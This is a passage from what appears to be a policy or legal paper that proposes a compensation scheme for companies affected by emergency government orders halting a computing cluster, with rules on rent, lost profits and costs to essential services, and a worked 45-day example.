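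The case for direct payment is stronger for essential services. A hospital that hired temporary staff because its scheduling software stopped could claim the expense, as third parties can claim their costs under the order in *Sinaloa Gold*. The scheme should cover reasonable extra spending but not lost income, and only if the hospital had a backup plan. Paying hospitals that had no plan would reward them for failing to prepare.

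### A scheme for the 45-day example

Congress could combine these parts as follows:

1. Nobody receives rent or lost profits for the first 24 hours, unless the order was unreasonable.
2. After that, the fund pays the rent, up to a daily cap, if the order lapses unconfirmed, a court sets it aside or the panel finds that there was no danger.
3. The money goes to whichever company bore the rent under the contract.
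4. The provider recovers its costs of carrying out the order in every case, and essential services recover reasonable extra spending whenever the fund pays rent.
5. The agency that issued the order pays 5% of each award.
6. The developer recovers lost profits only for an unreasonable order.
7. The panel deducts insurance and other compensation, and refuses payment to a company that caused the alarm through carelessness or hid evidence.

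Suppose an order against the assumed cluster lapses after 45 days and the daily cap is at least $6 million. The scheme would pay $264 million in rent, including $13.2 million from the agency. If the developer had kept paying rent, it would still be about $186 million short of its lost sales and would have to absorb that loss unless it could show that the order was unreasonable.
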